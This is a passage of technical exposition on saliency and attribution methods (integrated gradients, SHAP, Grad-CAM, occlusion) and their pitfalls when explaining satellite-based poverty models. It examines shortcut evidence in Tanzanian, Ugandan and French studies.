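where f(S) is the estimate when only the regions in S are visible. The fractions make this an average over every order in which someone could uncover the regions one by one. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, developed the version known as SHAP, in which f(S) is the model's expected output given the visible regions. The scores start from the average prediction and add up to the difference between it and the prediction for this image. For a weighted sum with independent inputs, they equal the weight times the distance from the average, so SHAP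 gives haze a zero in the three-input example, like integrated gradients with an average baseline.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can differ when inputs interact. Suppose an estimate equals the lower of a road score and a roof score, and a village scores 1 for roads and 3 for roofs. Against a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives roads all the credit, because the road score is the lower one all along the path. Shapley values give each half, because the estimate stays at zero until both scores rise above zero. Sundararajan and colleagues, who made this example with abstract variables, concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

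Fifteen regions have 32,768 combinations, and 20 have over a million. Letzgus and colleagues put the practical limit for exact Shapley values at 15 to 20 inputs in most problems, but a 224-by-224-pixel image has 50,176 pixels. Researchers therefore divide an image into a few larger regions, sample the combinations, or both. Many approximations also assume that the regions vary independently. Roofs and roads usually occur together, so under this assumption some scores would depend on the model's predictions for dense towns with no roads. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) presents methods meant to correct this.

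| Method | What a high score means | Finest detail | Work per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | A tiny change in the pixel would change the estimate a lot | Pixel | 1 backward pass |
| SmoothGrad | The same holds on average for noisy copies of the image | Pixel | About 50 backward passes |
| Integrated gradients | The pixel accounts for much of the difference from the baseline's estimate | Pixel | 20–300 backward passes |
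| Guided backpropagation | The pixel feeds features that raise the estimate | Pixel | 1 backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | The area contains features that raise the estimate | Cell of a coarse grid | Part of a backward pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | The pixel scores highly in both guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM | Pixel | About 2 backward passes |
| Occlusion | Hiding the patch lowers the estimate | Patch | Thousands of model runs |
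| SHAP | Uncovering the region raises the estimate, on average over what else is visible | Region | 32,768 model runs for 15 regions, fewer with sampling |

### Explaining one number

Researchers developed most of these methods for classifiers, which give a separate score to each class, such as "cat" and "dog". A poverty model usually gives a single continuous number. Letzgus and colleagues advise against using the methods unchanged on such models.

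If the attribution scores add up to the estimate, they have the same unit as the estimate, so on a 100-point wealth index a neighbourhood's roofs might contribute 12 points. This reading works for integrated gradients and Shapley values but not for plain gradients. Rescaling a gradient map could make its scores add up to the estimate, but Letzgus and colleagues think the rescaled scores would be unlikely to reflect what each input contributed.

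Choosing what to compare the estimate with is harder. A classifier's score has a natural zero at the boundary between "cat" and "not a cat", but wealth has no such point, so the user has to choose one. Letzgus and colleagues show how this choice affects the attribution with an auction in which one person bids 1,100 and another 900. If the reference is a price of zero, each bidder gets roughly half the credit for the final price. If it is a minimum price of 1,000, only the higher bidder gets any. Similarly, an aid programme with its poverty line at 20 would want to know why the model put a neighbourhood at 35 rather than 20, and the explanation for 35 rather than 0 may be different.

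Choosing a reference value still doesn't determine the baseline, because many images can have the same estimate. In the three-input model, the average image has an estimate of 0.56, and so does an image with the same roofs and roads as the village but haze of only 0.1375. With that second image as the baseline, haze gets the entire difference of 0.29. Letzgus and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over several such images, which makes the result depend less on any one of them but takes more computing.

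Discarding negative scores also has a different effect when a model has only one output. Selvaraju and colleagues discard them in Grad-CAM because, in a photograph of a cat and a dog, whatever lowers the score for "cat" probably belongs to the dog. In a wealth model, whatever lowers the estimate is the model's evidence of poverty, so a Grad-CAM map of a very poor village could come out nearly blank. Selvaraju and colleagues also describe a version that reverses the sign of the gradients, and a poverty researcher needs both maps.

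With models trained first on night lights and then on wealth, it is also easy to explain the wrong output. The gradient of the wealth estimate has to include the weights $w_j$ that the second-stage regression gives to the network's features $h_j(x)$:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_j w_j \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Without the regression weights, the map explains predicted brightness rather than predicted wealth. *Towards Explaining Satellite Based Poverty Predictions with Convolutional Neural Networks* describes earlier work by Liu and colleagues, who used guided backpropagation to find what makes a network predict bright lights. Contours of roads and areas of buildings stood out in cities. These features help explain the night-light predictions, but the regression could give them small or negative weights when it estimates wealth.

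### Settings for satellite images

Black is the usual baseline for photographs because a black picture contains no objects. In a night-light band, however, black means there is no electric light, which is common in poor villages. Integrated gradients also multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, black pixels score zero even if the model relies on them. In a satellite image, this could remove deep water, shadows and fresh asphalt from the attribution map.

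The baseline can also change without the user noticing, because researchers often rescale images before training, and an array of zeros may then represent medium grey or the average image. In the MICCAI Educational Challenge's *When Explanations Lie*, a tutorial on medical images, pixel values run from −1 to 1, so zero is grey and black is −1. Two teams that both report an "all-zero baseline" could therefore be using the two baselines in the haze example.

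Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, show that each baseline carries its own assumption about what it means for a feature to be missing. Expected gradients avoids relying on a single assumption by averaging over many training images as baselines, but *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) argues that this often exaggerates the importance of irrelevant background. When checking for suspected shortcuts, the main requirement is that the baseline differ from the image in the suspected feature. A map can't reveal reliance on haze if the image and the baseline are equally hazy. Region-based methods that fill a hidden region with the average of its neighbours have the same problem, because in a hazy image the fill is hazy too.

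For occlusion, patch size should be set in metres. The Tanzanian model's images have 10 m pixels, so an 8-pixel patch is 80 m wide and could hide several houses and a stretch of road. In an image with 0.6 m pixels, the same patch is about 5 m wide and might cover half a roof. In the Tanzanian study, details of 20–30 m mattered most to the model, which suggests patches of 2 or 3 pixels. Covering the image once with 3-pixel patches takes about 5,600 runs. A square patch of any size is poorly suited to roads, because it hides one short piece and leaves the rest visible. Masking the whole road is a better test of whether the model uses it. The training images also probably contained nothing like a grey square, and Sundararajan and colleagues warn that an output can change simply because an altered image is unlike the training data.

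Infrared bands make a map harder to interpret, because people usually view it on top of an ordinary colour picture. If the map takes the largest value across all bands, as Simonyan and colleagues did across colours, it may highlight a field because of its infrared brightness while the viewer looks for an explanation in its visible colour. Adding the bands' scores together can be worse. Healthy plants are bright in near infrared and dark in red, so a model may detect vegetation from the difference between the two. The two bands could then get scores of +0.3 and −0.3, which add up to zero even though the model is responding to that spot. Separate maps for visible light, infrared and night lights avoid both problems. Grad-CAM can't provide them for a network that takes in all the bands together, because the network's feature maps have already mixed the bands.

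Researchers also have to decide whether to keep the sign of each score. *BEExAI* (2024), a set of tests for attribution methods, ranks features by absolute value when the output is a continuous number, because positive and negative contributions both change it. Absolute values are reasonable for finding out what the model uses, but the sign is needed to tell whether a dry field raised or lowered the estimate. The sign is less informative for plain gradients, since it only describes how the estimate would change if the pixel became brighter. A metal roof may be brighter than dark soil but darker than pale sand, so the same kind of roof could get opposite signs in two villages.

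Colour scales can also mislead. Scaling each map to its own maximum makes weak and strong scores look equally intense, according to the MICCAI tutorial. In a poverty study, a village where roofs contribute 2 points could look like one where they contribute 20. Using one scale for all villages prevents this.

Finally, nobody can inspect thousands of maps, so researchers average them. Averaging pixel by pixel is of little use, because the same position may be a roof in one village and a river in the next. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, average within named segments instead. For a map A and a segment covering the set of pixels M, the mean score is

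$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{(i,j) \in M} A_{ij}$$

They take the absolute value after averaging, so a segment with scores of +0.3 and −0.3 gets zero. Taking absolute values first would give 0.3. The order matters a great deal when the baseline is the average image. In a weighted sum, each input's signed scores then average to exactly zero over the training images, because its deviations from its mean cancel out. Haze would appear harmless across the dataset, however large its weight. Taking absolute values first solves that problem, but Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022), in *Summarize with Caution*, call the resulting averages "makeshift", since the underlying methods are designed to explain single predictions. An average can also hide a rare shortcut. If gas flares appear in 1% of the images, their average score over all images will be tiny even if they ruin the estimates for those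 villages, so it helps to look at the highest-scoring images too.

### Why a high score is not a cause of wealth

Suppose a map has no technical errors and attributes 12 points to metal roofs. The roofs raised the model's estimate by 12 points compared with the chosen baseline, but this doesn't mean that putting a metal roof on a house would make the family 12 points richer. The model learned from surveys that measured different households at different times, and according to the Tanzanian study, such surveys can't establish causes.

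A feature can also get a high score without carrying information about wealth. Haze has the largest weight in the three-input model, but the formula doesn't show why. Haze may have been correlated with wealth in the training images. Or it may be unrelated to wealth and act as a suppressor, an input that helps the model correct another input, for instance by compensating for roofs being harder to see through haze. The scores would be the same in both cases, but the model would be using haze as a sign of wealth only in the first.

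## A Tanzanian wealth model examined by maps and by edited images

For years after the first satellite poverty models appeared, few researchers used attribution maps or any other method to find out what the models relied on. Hall, Ohlsson and Rögnvaldsson (2022), in *A review of explainable AI in the satellite data, deep machine learning*, reviewed the literature to see who had tried. They started from about 100 papers and kept 32, all of which used deep neural networks and satellite images to predict poverty or wealth as measured by surveys. They graded each paper green, yellow or red on nine points.

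Two of these points concern what a model has learned. A paper had to describe the model's properties in a way that people could understand, for example with saliency maps, to get a green for interpretability. To get a green for explainability, it had to address why the model rated some villages as poor and others not, or what would have to change in an image for the model to rate a village as wealthier. According to the review, few researchers tried to interpret their models, and very few tried to explain a prediction. Most of the explainable models were linear models or simple decision trees, which people can understand without any special method.

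Yeh and colleagues' study of 20,000 African villages got green on all three transparency points because they described their methods well and published their data and code. It got yellow for interpretability and red for explainability, because it offered only what Hall and colleagues call anecdotal illustrations of how the network responded to different images. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that their network is harder to interpret than simpler models and that this may discourage policymakers from using it.

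An earlier version of the review, *Satellite Image and Machine Learning based Knowledge Extraction* (2022), covers a somewhat different set of 30 papers. It mentions three, including Xie and colleagues' Ugandan study, that displayed the filters their networks had learned. Such pictures show what a filter responds to, but not whether the wealth estimate depends on it.

The review did find some indirect evidence about what these models use. One study got equally good predictions from low-resolution images, so the useful features may not be small. Another found that a model first trained on night lights could not track changes in wealth in Rwanda between 2005 and 2015, which suggests that its features change very slowly. Roads and roofs change slowly, but coastlines and soil hardly change at all. A model that had learned to recognise rich regions by such fixed features would fail in the same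 way, so the result is a reason to worry about shortcuts.

In 2026, Tan and colleagues found that research still concentrates on predictive performance and that the importance of individual features remains poorly understood.

### A network trained on brightness

The three reviewers then joined Hamid Sarmadi and others to examine one model in detail. Their paper, *Towards Explaining Satellite Based Poverty Predictions with Convolutional Neural Networks*, calls earlier efforts anecdotal because they showed only a few example filter responses. It covers the 608 Tanzanian clusters that the experts and GPT-4o also judged.

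The researchers used daytime images with 10 m pixels and MobileNet-V2, a compact network already trained on ImageNet. They trained it further to predict night-time brightness, then fitted a ridge regression from its features to the wealth index. As Sarmadi and colleagues explain in their 2024 follow-up, the network's target was not the brightness x itself but

$$\log_{10}(1 + x)$$

An unlit place scores 0, a brightness of 9 scores 1 and a brightness of 99 scores 2, so a few very bright city centres don't dominate the training. In one version, the network also received the eight images surrounding each cluster's own image, making a three-by-three block.

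The wealth model's R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.67 across versions. In the follow-up, a slightly revised network predicted brightness at the same clusters with an R² of 0.81. The network's features therefore predict brightness better than they predict wealth, and if some of them are shortcuts to brightness, the wealth regression can use those too.

The follow-up also reports that the model separated the richest of five classes from the other four with a Matthews correlation of 0.71, but separated the poorest class from the rest with a correlation of only 0.19. The model has therefore mostly learned to recognise rich places.

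### Maps that highlight the sea

The researchers computed Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM maps for the wealth estimates. The Grad-CAM maps were inconsistent, and some highlighted open ocean. The Guided Grad-CAM maps were more consistent and tended to highlight built structures. The researchers found none of the maps very convincing.

The ocean looks like an obvious shortcut because nobody lives on open water, and a model has a plausible reason to use it. Dar es Salaam, Tanzania's largest city, and Zanzibar's main town are both on the coast. If coastal clusters are richer than average, sea in an image predicts wealth. Relying on it might be acceptable in a national map of Tanzania, but it would be useless for choosing among coastal villages and misleading in a country with a poor coast.

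O'Brien's thesis *Seeing What We Can't* (2023) reports something similar for a different model. O'Brien trained a network to predict consumption in Ethiopia, Malawi and Nigeria, with an R² of 0.74, and used several interpretability methods to look for implicit biases. Among the features a person could identify, roads, urban infrastructure and coastlines had the most influence. Ethiopia and Malawi have no sea coast, so the coastline result must come from Nigeria, where Lagos is on the coast, or from lake shores. The analysis was qualitative, so it also depends on how someone read the pictures.

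The Tanzanian maps are weaker evidence against the model than they look because of how Grad-CAM assigns scores. It multiplies each feature's strength in a cell by that feature's weight, so it compares the cell with one in which every feature is zero, not with ordinary land. Suppose a typical cell of Tanzanian land contributes 0.03 to the estimate and a cell of open ocean contributes 0.02. The map would highlight the ocean because 0.02 is positive, but replacing the sea with land would raise the estimate, so the sea counts slightly against wealth. The highlighted ocean could therefore mean that the model uses sea as a shortcut to a higher wealth estimate, or that sea lowers the estimate relative to land.

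The maps are also very coarse. A standard MobileNet-V2 shrinks an image 32-fold in each direction before its last layer, so with 10 m pixels each Grad-CAM cell is 320 m wide. An image 2 km wide is only six or seven cells across, and a small village might fit inside one of them. The map could then show that the model responded to the area around the village, but not whether it responded to the roofs, the road or the trees between the houses.

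Guided Grad-CAM looks better, possibly for reasons that have little to do with the model. Its guided backpropagation component tends to trace edges and other fine detail, so houses and roads stand out. Calm water has few edges, so the combined map is close to zero there even if the model relies on the sea, and the map can't rule that out. Selvaraju and colleagues also show that, for an image of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation gives nearly the same map for the answer "cat" as for the answer "dog". It might likewise highlight the same Tanzanian houses for a model of wealth and a model of brightness.

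### Why the 0.99 correlation was to be expected

The study also reports that the sum of the values in each Grad-CAM map had a correlation of 0.99 with the model's output. This match follows from how the model and the method are built, so it isn't evidence that the maps capture nearly everything the model does.

The network averages each feature map and the regression weights the averages, so the estimate f is a constant b plus a sum over the image's cells. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the strength of feature k in cell (i, j), $w_k$ the feature's regression weight and Z the number of cells. Raising any one cell of feature map k by one unit raises the estimate by $w_k/Z$. Grad-CAM's weight for the feature, $\alpha_k$, is the average of these equal gradients, so it is also $w_k/Z$.

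Before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, the whole map therefore adds up to

$$\sum_{i,j} \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij} = \sum_k w_k \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = f - b$$

This is the model's output minus a constant, so its correlation with the output is exactly 1 across any set of villages. Selvaraju and colleagues use the same reordering of sums to show that Grad-CAM generalises an older method called class activation mapping.

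The identity holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network or of a model that used only the sea. Suppose the images of three coastal villages have four cells each, and b is −0.5.

| Village | Houses | Road | Fields | Sea | Sum | Sum without negatives | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
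| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The sea has the highest score in every village, yet the sum of the positive scores has a correlation of 0.999 with the estimate. Swapping the scores for the houses and the sea would make the map look much more sensible without changing the correlation. This is because the sum doesn't depend on where the scores are in the image, which is all anyone wants to learn from the map.

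Only removing the negative values can break the match. This step adds the size of the negative scores back to the total, so the correlation falls if villages differ a lot in how much evidence of poverty their images contain. A correlation of 0.99 means that the negative scores were small, or that they rose and fell with the estimate. It doesn't show whether the model uses roofs or ocean.

### Shuffling, filtering and removing colour

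The researchers also edited the images by cutting them into tiles and shuffling the tiles, filtering out patterns of particular sizes, and removing the colour. After each change they ran the images through the network and measured how well its features still predicted wealth. They concluded that object sizes and pixel colours are important, and that details of 20–30 m matter most.

Shuffling an image's tiles destroys the layout of a place but keeps its contents. If a model relies on houses lining a road, or on a settlement having a dense centre and a sparse edge, shuffling should make its predictions less accurate. The effect depends on tile size, since a large tile may hold a whole neighbourhood and a small one only part of a house.

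For this kind of network, however, part of the result is fixed in advance, much like the 0.99. The regression receives only the average of each feature map, which doesn't change when the map's cells are rearranged. Moving a large tile therefore affects the features mainly along the tile's borders, where it has new neighbours. If the model stays accurate when large tiles are shuffled, that may show only that the network averages its feature maps. It wouldn't show that layout is unrelated to wealth, or that a different network couldn't use it.

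Any image is a sum of patterns that repeat at different widths, and a frequency filter removes some of those patterns. Removing the narrow ones blurs the image, while removing the wide ones evens out gradual changes in brightness but keeps outlines and texture. By removing one range of widths at a time, researchers can find the range whose removal worsens the predictions most.

Each pixel in these images covers 10 m, so 20–30 m is two or three pixels, close to the limit of what the images can show. Hall and colleagues cite a textbook rule that an object should cover at least four pixels to be observable, which here means a square 20 m on a side. The model may therefore be using the finest detail available, rather than preferring objects of this size to smaller ones. A large building, a cluster of small houses, a clearing or a small field would all fit the range.

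Filtering out fine detail reduced the predictive power of the Tanzanian features, so haze and regional differences in soil colour are unlikely to explain all of the model's accuracy. Both are smooth, and a model that relied only on smooth features would have lost little. They could still explain some of the accuracy. Haze also weakens the contrast of fine detail, and the texture of fields or trees can identify a region, just as soil colour can.

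### The regression was fitted again each time

One detail of the method changes what all these edits can show. The researchers always repeated the ridge regression for the modified images. The network stayed the same, but each edit got its own set of weights. The original model is

$$f(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b$$

where h(x) stands for the network's features. To learn whether this model uses colour, we would keep w and b, give it images without colour, and see how much worse its estimates become. The researchers instead looked for new weights w′ that made the best of the features h(x′) from the edited images x′. This measures how much information about wealth remains in the features after the edit.

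The difference can be large. Suppose each image gives a colour score and a roof score, both correlated with wealth, and the original model uses only colour. We then remove the colour information by giving every village the average colour score, 2.5.

| Village | Wealth | Colour | Roofs | Original model without colour | Refitted model without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 13 |
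| B | 20 | 2 | 2 | 25 | 21 |
| C | 30 | 3 | 4 | 25 | 37 |
| D | 40 | 4 | 3 | 25 | 29 |

The original model has an R² of 1. Without colour, it gives every village the same estimate and its R² drops to 0, which correctly shows that it relied only on colour. The refitted model uses roofs instead and reaches 0.64. Anyone who saw only that figure would think colour was helpful but far from essential. If colour was a shortcut, such as a tint that identifies a region, the refitting test would make the original model look much safer than it is.

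There is a good reason to refit, though. Removing colour or shuffling tiles produces images unlike any the network has processed before, which can push all the estimates up or down together. With the old weights, that shift alone could make R² fall sharply, and new weights correct it. Refitting is the right way to find out which properties of an image carry information about wealth, which seems to be what the researchers mostly wanted to know.

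If accuracy falls even after refitting, the result is more informative. The original model was more accurate than anything the regression could build from the edited images, so it probably used something that the edit removed. However, the network learned its filters from ordinary colour images and may extract features poorly from grey or filtered ones, so the information could still be in the picture but missing from the features. Retraining the whole network on edited images would distinguish between these explanations. Either could still explain why 20–30 m details appear important.

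### What maximum wealth looks like

The synthesised images avoid the problem of refitting, because they come from a model with fixed weights. The researchers started from random noise and repeatedly changed the pixels in whatever way raised the predicted wealth. In its simplest form, each step is

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}$$

where η sets the size of the step. This resembles training, except that the weights stay the same and the image changes.

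In a November 2023 article for The Conversation, the team describes the images as ethereal and not much like ordinary satellite photographs. The researchers interpret the blobs and lines in them as clusters of homes connected by streets, and think the blue hue might indicate coastal areas. Each run starts from different noise and produces a different image.

The blue hue fits the sea hypothesis, and it is more direct evidence than the Grad-CAM maps because it shows a change that raised the estimate. But the blue could also come from painted roofs or from haze, which looks bluish in satellite images because air scatters blue light more than red. The synthesised images are also unlike any real village. They show what can raise the estimate, which may differ from what separates one Tanzanian village from another, because a feature could dominate these images and hardly vary among the 608 real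 ones.

The article also shows a sequence of images that begins with a real village the model rates as poor. The researchers suspected that the low rating came from the village's sparse roads and buildings. In the later images, more roads and houses appear and the predicted wealth rises, which the researchers take as confirmation that these features influence the model.

How much this confirms depends on how the roads were added. If a person drew them, the sequence tested the model, because the estimate could have stayed the same. But the article also says the image was adjusted repeatedly until it approached what the network associates with wealth. If those adjustments followed the gradient, each one was chosen because it raised the estimate, so the rise confirms nothing, and the roads and houses are an interpretation of the new marks. Either way, the sequence lacks a comparison, such as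 the same village with a strip of sea, a blue tint or random marks added, to show whether the model responds to roads in particular.

### Which shortcuts remain possible

The evidence is uneven across the list of suspected shortcuts, and strongest for the features researchers hoped to find, such as buildings and streets. Guided Grad-CAM highlights built structures, the synthesised images contain what look like streets and houses, and the filter test points to details of about the right size. The first two findings are not independent, because both come from the model's gradients and both rely on a person to identify the shapes. Still, it would be surprising if the model ignored buildings altogether, given how useful building density was among the expert-defined features. None of the tests separates the number of buildings from their quality, so the model may still be using the urban-rural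 divide as a shortcut.

The model could also have learned the daytime appearance of brightly lit places that aren't rich, such as ports. The study's pictures are poorly suited to finding such errors because the synthesised images show only what raises an estimate, and Grad-CAM discards whatever lowers it. Neither shows what the model uses as evidence of poverty, which is where the model is weakest.

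Clouds could be another shortcut. For the follow-up, Sarmadi and colleagues limited cloud cover to 25% of each image, which suggests that some of the 2023 images were cloudier. If cloudier regions tend to be richer or poorer than others, clouds predict wealth. An attribution map would show this poorly, and refitting the regression could hide it by shifting weight to other features.

The most specific suspicion is still that the model treats the sea as a sign of wealth, and this would be fairly easy to test. The researchers could replace the water in the coastal images with ordinary farmland and run the edited images through the original model without refitting it. If the estimates fell sharply, the suspicion would be correct. The researchers could also check whether the model overestimates the wealth of poor clusters on the coast more than that of equally poor clusters inland. There may not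 be many poor coastal clusters among the 608, but even a few dozen would be better evidence than a saliency map that highlights the ocean.

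## Attribution over named objects and land uses

Anyone reading the Tanzanian maps had to judge by eye whether a bright patch was a row of houses or a strip of sea. Researchers can avoid this by assigning scores to named objects or land uses. Some count objects such as trucks and buildings and predict wealth from the counts, so each score belongs to a named input. Others keep the ordinary network, lay a labelled map of land uses or objects over its attribution map, and add up the scores under each label.

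### Counting trucks in Uganda

*Generating Interpretable Poverty Maps using Object Detection in Satellite Images* (Ayush, Uzkent and colleagues, 2020) predicts poverty in 320 Ugandan clusters from object counts. The survey data, from 2011–12, measure consumption in dollars per person per day, rather than assets. The published cluster locations are off by up to 5 km in each direction, so the researchers used a 10 km square around each point. Covering one square at 30 cm per pixel takes 1,156 images.

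Nobody had labelled the objects in these images. The researchers therefore trained a detector, which draws labelled boxes around objects, on xView, a worldwide collection of satellite images with about a million labelled objects. They sorted its object types into ten classes, including trucks, passenger vehicles, buildings and maritime vessels. In Uganda the detector drew 768,404 boxes, about 2,400 per cluster. The input for cluster i is just ten numbers, one for each class ℓ:

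$$m_i[\ell] = \sum_{j=1}^{1156} (\text{boxes of class } \ell \text{ in image } j)$$

Gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones, then predicted consumption from the ten counts. The researchers tested the model on one cluster at a time and trained it on the rest, leaving out any whose square overlapped the test square. Its predictions had a squared correlation of 0.54 with the survey, compared with 0.41 for Jean and colleagues' night-lights method and 0.04 for a network trained directly on the central daytime image of each cluster.

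The 0.54 is the best result from 32 combinations of features and regression methods, so it is probably a little too high. But all eight combinations that used boosted trees scored above 0.41. Ordinary linear regression on the same ten counts reached only 0.31, so much of the accuracy comes from how the trees combine the counts. The rules that the trees build are hard for people to read, even though the ten counts are easy to read.

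Ayush and colleagues used SHAP to find out which counts mattered. SHAP divides the difference between each prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. Trucks had the largest total effect, and more trucks meant a higher estimate. Passenger vehicles, maritime vessels and engineering vehicles (such as cranes and excavators) followed, with similar scores. The estimate hardly changed as the number of buildings rose.

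The researchers also set one count at a time to zero in the test clusters, and accuracy fell most when they zeroed the truck count. Unlike the refitted regressions in the Tanzanian study, this test keeps the original model, so it measures what that model relies on. But it creates odd inputs, such as a town with thousands of cars and no trucks. It also can't show that truck counts are necessary, because a model trained without them might do as well with passenger vehicles, which are common in the same places.

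### What the detector may have been counting

The ranking is based on boxes that the detector labelled "truck", which may not match the actual trucks. Ayush and colleagues checked the detector in Uganda by hand-labelling ten of roughly 370,000 images. The detector found about 45% of the trucks and 50% of the buildings in those ten images.

Missing half the trucks needn't matter. If the detector missed the same share everywhere, the villages would keep their order, and a decision tree only asks whether a count is above or below some cut-off. False detections are a bigger worry. Suppose the detector finds 45% of trucks but also mistakes 5% of metal sheds for trucks:

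$$\text{count} = 0.45 \times \text{trucks} + 0.05 \times \text{sheds}$$

A village with 20 trucks and 100 sheds gets a truck count of 14, while another with 20 trucks and 600 sheds gets 39. SHAP would credit the second village's higher estimate to trucks, although both villages have 20.

One of the study's results makes this more plausible. The main model used only boxes in which the detector's confidence was at least 0.6. When the researchers lowered this threshold to very small values, the squared correlation was still about 0.3 to 0.5. They noticed that the proportions of the classes stayed similar at every threshold and suggested that these ratios may matter more than the counts. That could be right, but many of the "trucks" at low thresholds are probably something else, and whatever the detector mistakes for trucks may be what predicts consumption. A person could check this by marking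 a few hundred truck boxes in rich and poor clusters as right or wrong. If the error rate differed between rich and poor clusters, the truck count would partly reflect something other than the number of trucks.

Correctly detected trucks can also be a proxy for transport access. Ayush and colleagues point out that places with many trucks have better roads and transport links. In a 10 km square, the trucks may be on a highway several kilometres from the village that the surveyors visited. Highway access is a reasonable proxy for consumption, but not in regions where trucks pass through poor villages without stopping. Vehicle counts also depend on when the picture was taken. In *Beyond surveys*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) mention this problem with cars and motorcycles in their street photographs of rural China.

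The maritime vessels are more suspicious. Uganda has no sea coast, but it has large lakes, and its capital is close to Lake Victoria. The detector was poor at identifying vessels even on xView's test images. Whether the boxes contain real boats or patches of glare on the water, the model could use a high count as a sign that a cluster is near a lake. That would be the same kind of shortcut as the sea in Tanzania, although the label "maritime vessels" makes it look more legitimate.

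Some named features are themselves shortcuts. *Household-level food-insecurity prediction from experience-scale surveys and open geospatial data*, a study of Nigeria, trained boosted trees on inputs that included the latitude and longitude of each cluster. These two received 19.8% of the total SHAP credit, second only to the household's wealth index at 30.6%. If households from one cluster appear in both the training and test data, a model can use the coordinates to recognise the cluster and predict from the neighbours' answers. The researchers trained one model with that kind of split and another with whole clusters held out. The coordinates' share of the credit was essentially the same in both, so it did not reveal that the test with shared clusters was too easy.

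### Land uses in French cities

Counting objects replaces the original network with a different model. In *Interpretable socioeconomic status inference from aerial imagery through urban patterns*, Levy Abitbol and Karsai (2020) instead tried to explain a network that predicts socioeconomic status directly from aerial photographs of France. They combined the photographs with a detailed socioeconomic map from the national statistics institute and with the European Urban Atlas, which classifies urban land by use, such as housing, industry or parkland. They used class activation mapping, the family of methods that includes Grad-CAM, and compared the highlighted areas with these classes.

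A comparison like this has to allow for area, because a class that covers most of a picture will collect most of the score by chance. One way is to divide a class's share of the total score by its share of the area. For land use u, covering |u| of the image's N pixels, and a map A with no negative values,

$$r_u = \frac{\sum_{p \in u} A_p \,/\, \sum_p A_p}{|u| / N}$$

Suppose housing covers 40% of a neighbourhood and gets 60% of the score, while parks cover 20% and get 20%. Dividing share of score by share of area gives housing a ratio of 1.5 and parks a ratio of 1, so parks get no more of the score than their area would predict. If the amount of parkland were the best guide to income across the city, we might expect a network that used it to give parks a higher ratio.

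Levy Abitbol and Karsai found a similar mismatch. Some land uses correlate with high or low status in France, but they conclude that the trained model does not use these correlations when it makes its predictions. A feature's correlation with wealth is therefore not enough to show that a network uses it. The maps also give no sign that the network took the shortcut of recognising the type of district and predicting that type's average status, which is mildly reassuring.

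The overlap can't rule it out, though. A neighbourhood may look rich partly because it has no factories, and a saliency map can't highlight what is absent. Land-use classes are also broad, so a high score for housing, like the highlighted buildings in Tanzania, doesn't show which property of the houses matters. To find out whether the network uses parks, someone would have to edit the parks in the images and see if the prediction changes.

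### Segment Attribution Tables

Hinns and Martens extend this approach to any objects that a segmentation model can outline and name. They rank the segments in each image by the average scores described earlier, and record each segment's name, score, rank, size and position in a Segment Attribution Table. They then combine the tables from all images by segment name.

Many segments appear in only some of the images, and there are two ways to average them. If segment k has score $a_k^{(i)}$ in image i and appears in $n_k$ of N images, the relative and absolute averages are

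$$\text{relative} = \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_i a_k^{(i)}, \qquad \text{absolute} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_i a_k^{(i)}$$

Suppose gas flares appear in 2 of 100 satellite images with a score of 0.5, and roofs appear in all 100 with a score of 0.2. The relative average, taken only over images that contain the object, is 0.5 for flares and 0.2 for roofs. The absolute average, taken over all 100 images, is only 0.01 for flares, which makes them easy to miss. The relative average is therefore better for finding rare shortcuts, as long as the table also shows how many images each average is based on.

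Segment size can also affect the ranking. A field of 10,000 pixels with an average score of 0.001 has a total of 10, while a roof of 100 pixels with an average of 0.02 has a total of 2, so the field ranks above the roof by total but below it by average. Hinns and Martens record both but base their rankings on the average, which favours small, concentrated features such as watermarks.

They tested the method on networks that tell horses from zebras. They placed watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra training pictures and varied the proportion of watermarked pictures from one network to the next. Then they measured each network's accuracy on two versions of the test pictures, one with no watermarks and one with a watermark on every zebra.

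The tables showed a clear signal once about 15% of the training zebras had watermarks. Accuracy on the two test versions stayed similar until the proportion passed 25%. Above that, the watermark's average rank among the twelve segments improved only from about 2.3 to 1.5, while the gap in accuracy grew from 3.6 to 50 percentage points. When the gap reached 50 points, the network had learned only the watermark. It classified every unmarked picture as a horse, which was right half the time, and classified every picture correctly when the zebras had watermarks.

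The tables revealed the shortcut before accuracy did, but this accuracy test is not very sensitive, because a network that has learned both stripes and watermarks will recognise a zebra with or without the mark. Adding watermarks to images of horses would make the two cues conflict and might have exposed the shortcut much earlier. The ranks are also a poor measure of how serious the problem is, since they barely changed while the damage went from slight to total.

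A bigger limitation is that the experimenters knew what they were looking for. They gave the segmentation model a list of twelve names, and for this test they replaced "neck" with "watermark". Hinns and Martens criticise an earlier method because someone has to choose the segment in advance, so it can't find unknown patterns. Their own test has much the same weakness. The segmentation model can also produce segments without a list, but this experiment doesn't show whether it would have outlined the watermark that way.

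They also tried the method on photographs of people climbing, diving and fishing, where the training pictures tied each activity to one setting, such as climbing to rock walls. They compared a network trained on those pictures with one also trained on more varied settings. In the second network, rock and water generally scored lower and the person scored higher, but the person was the top segment in only one of the six rankings. The segments were ordinary parts of the scene, so finding them took less inside knowledge than finding the watermark.

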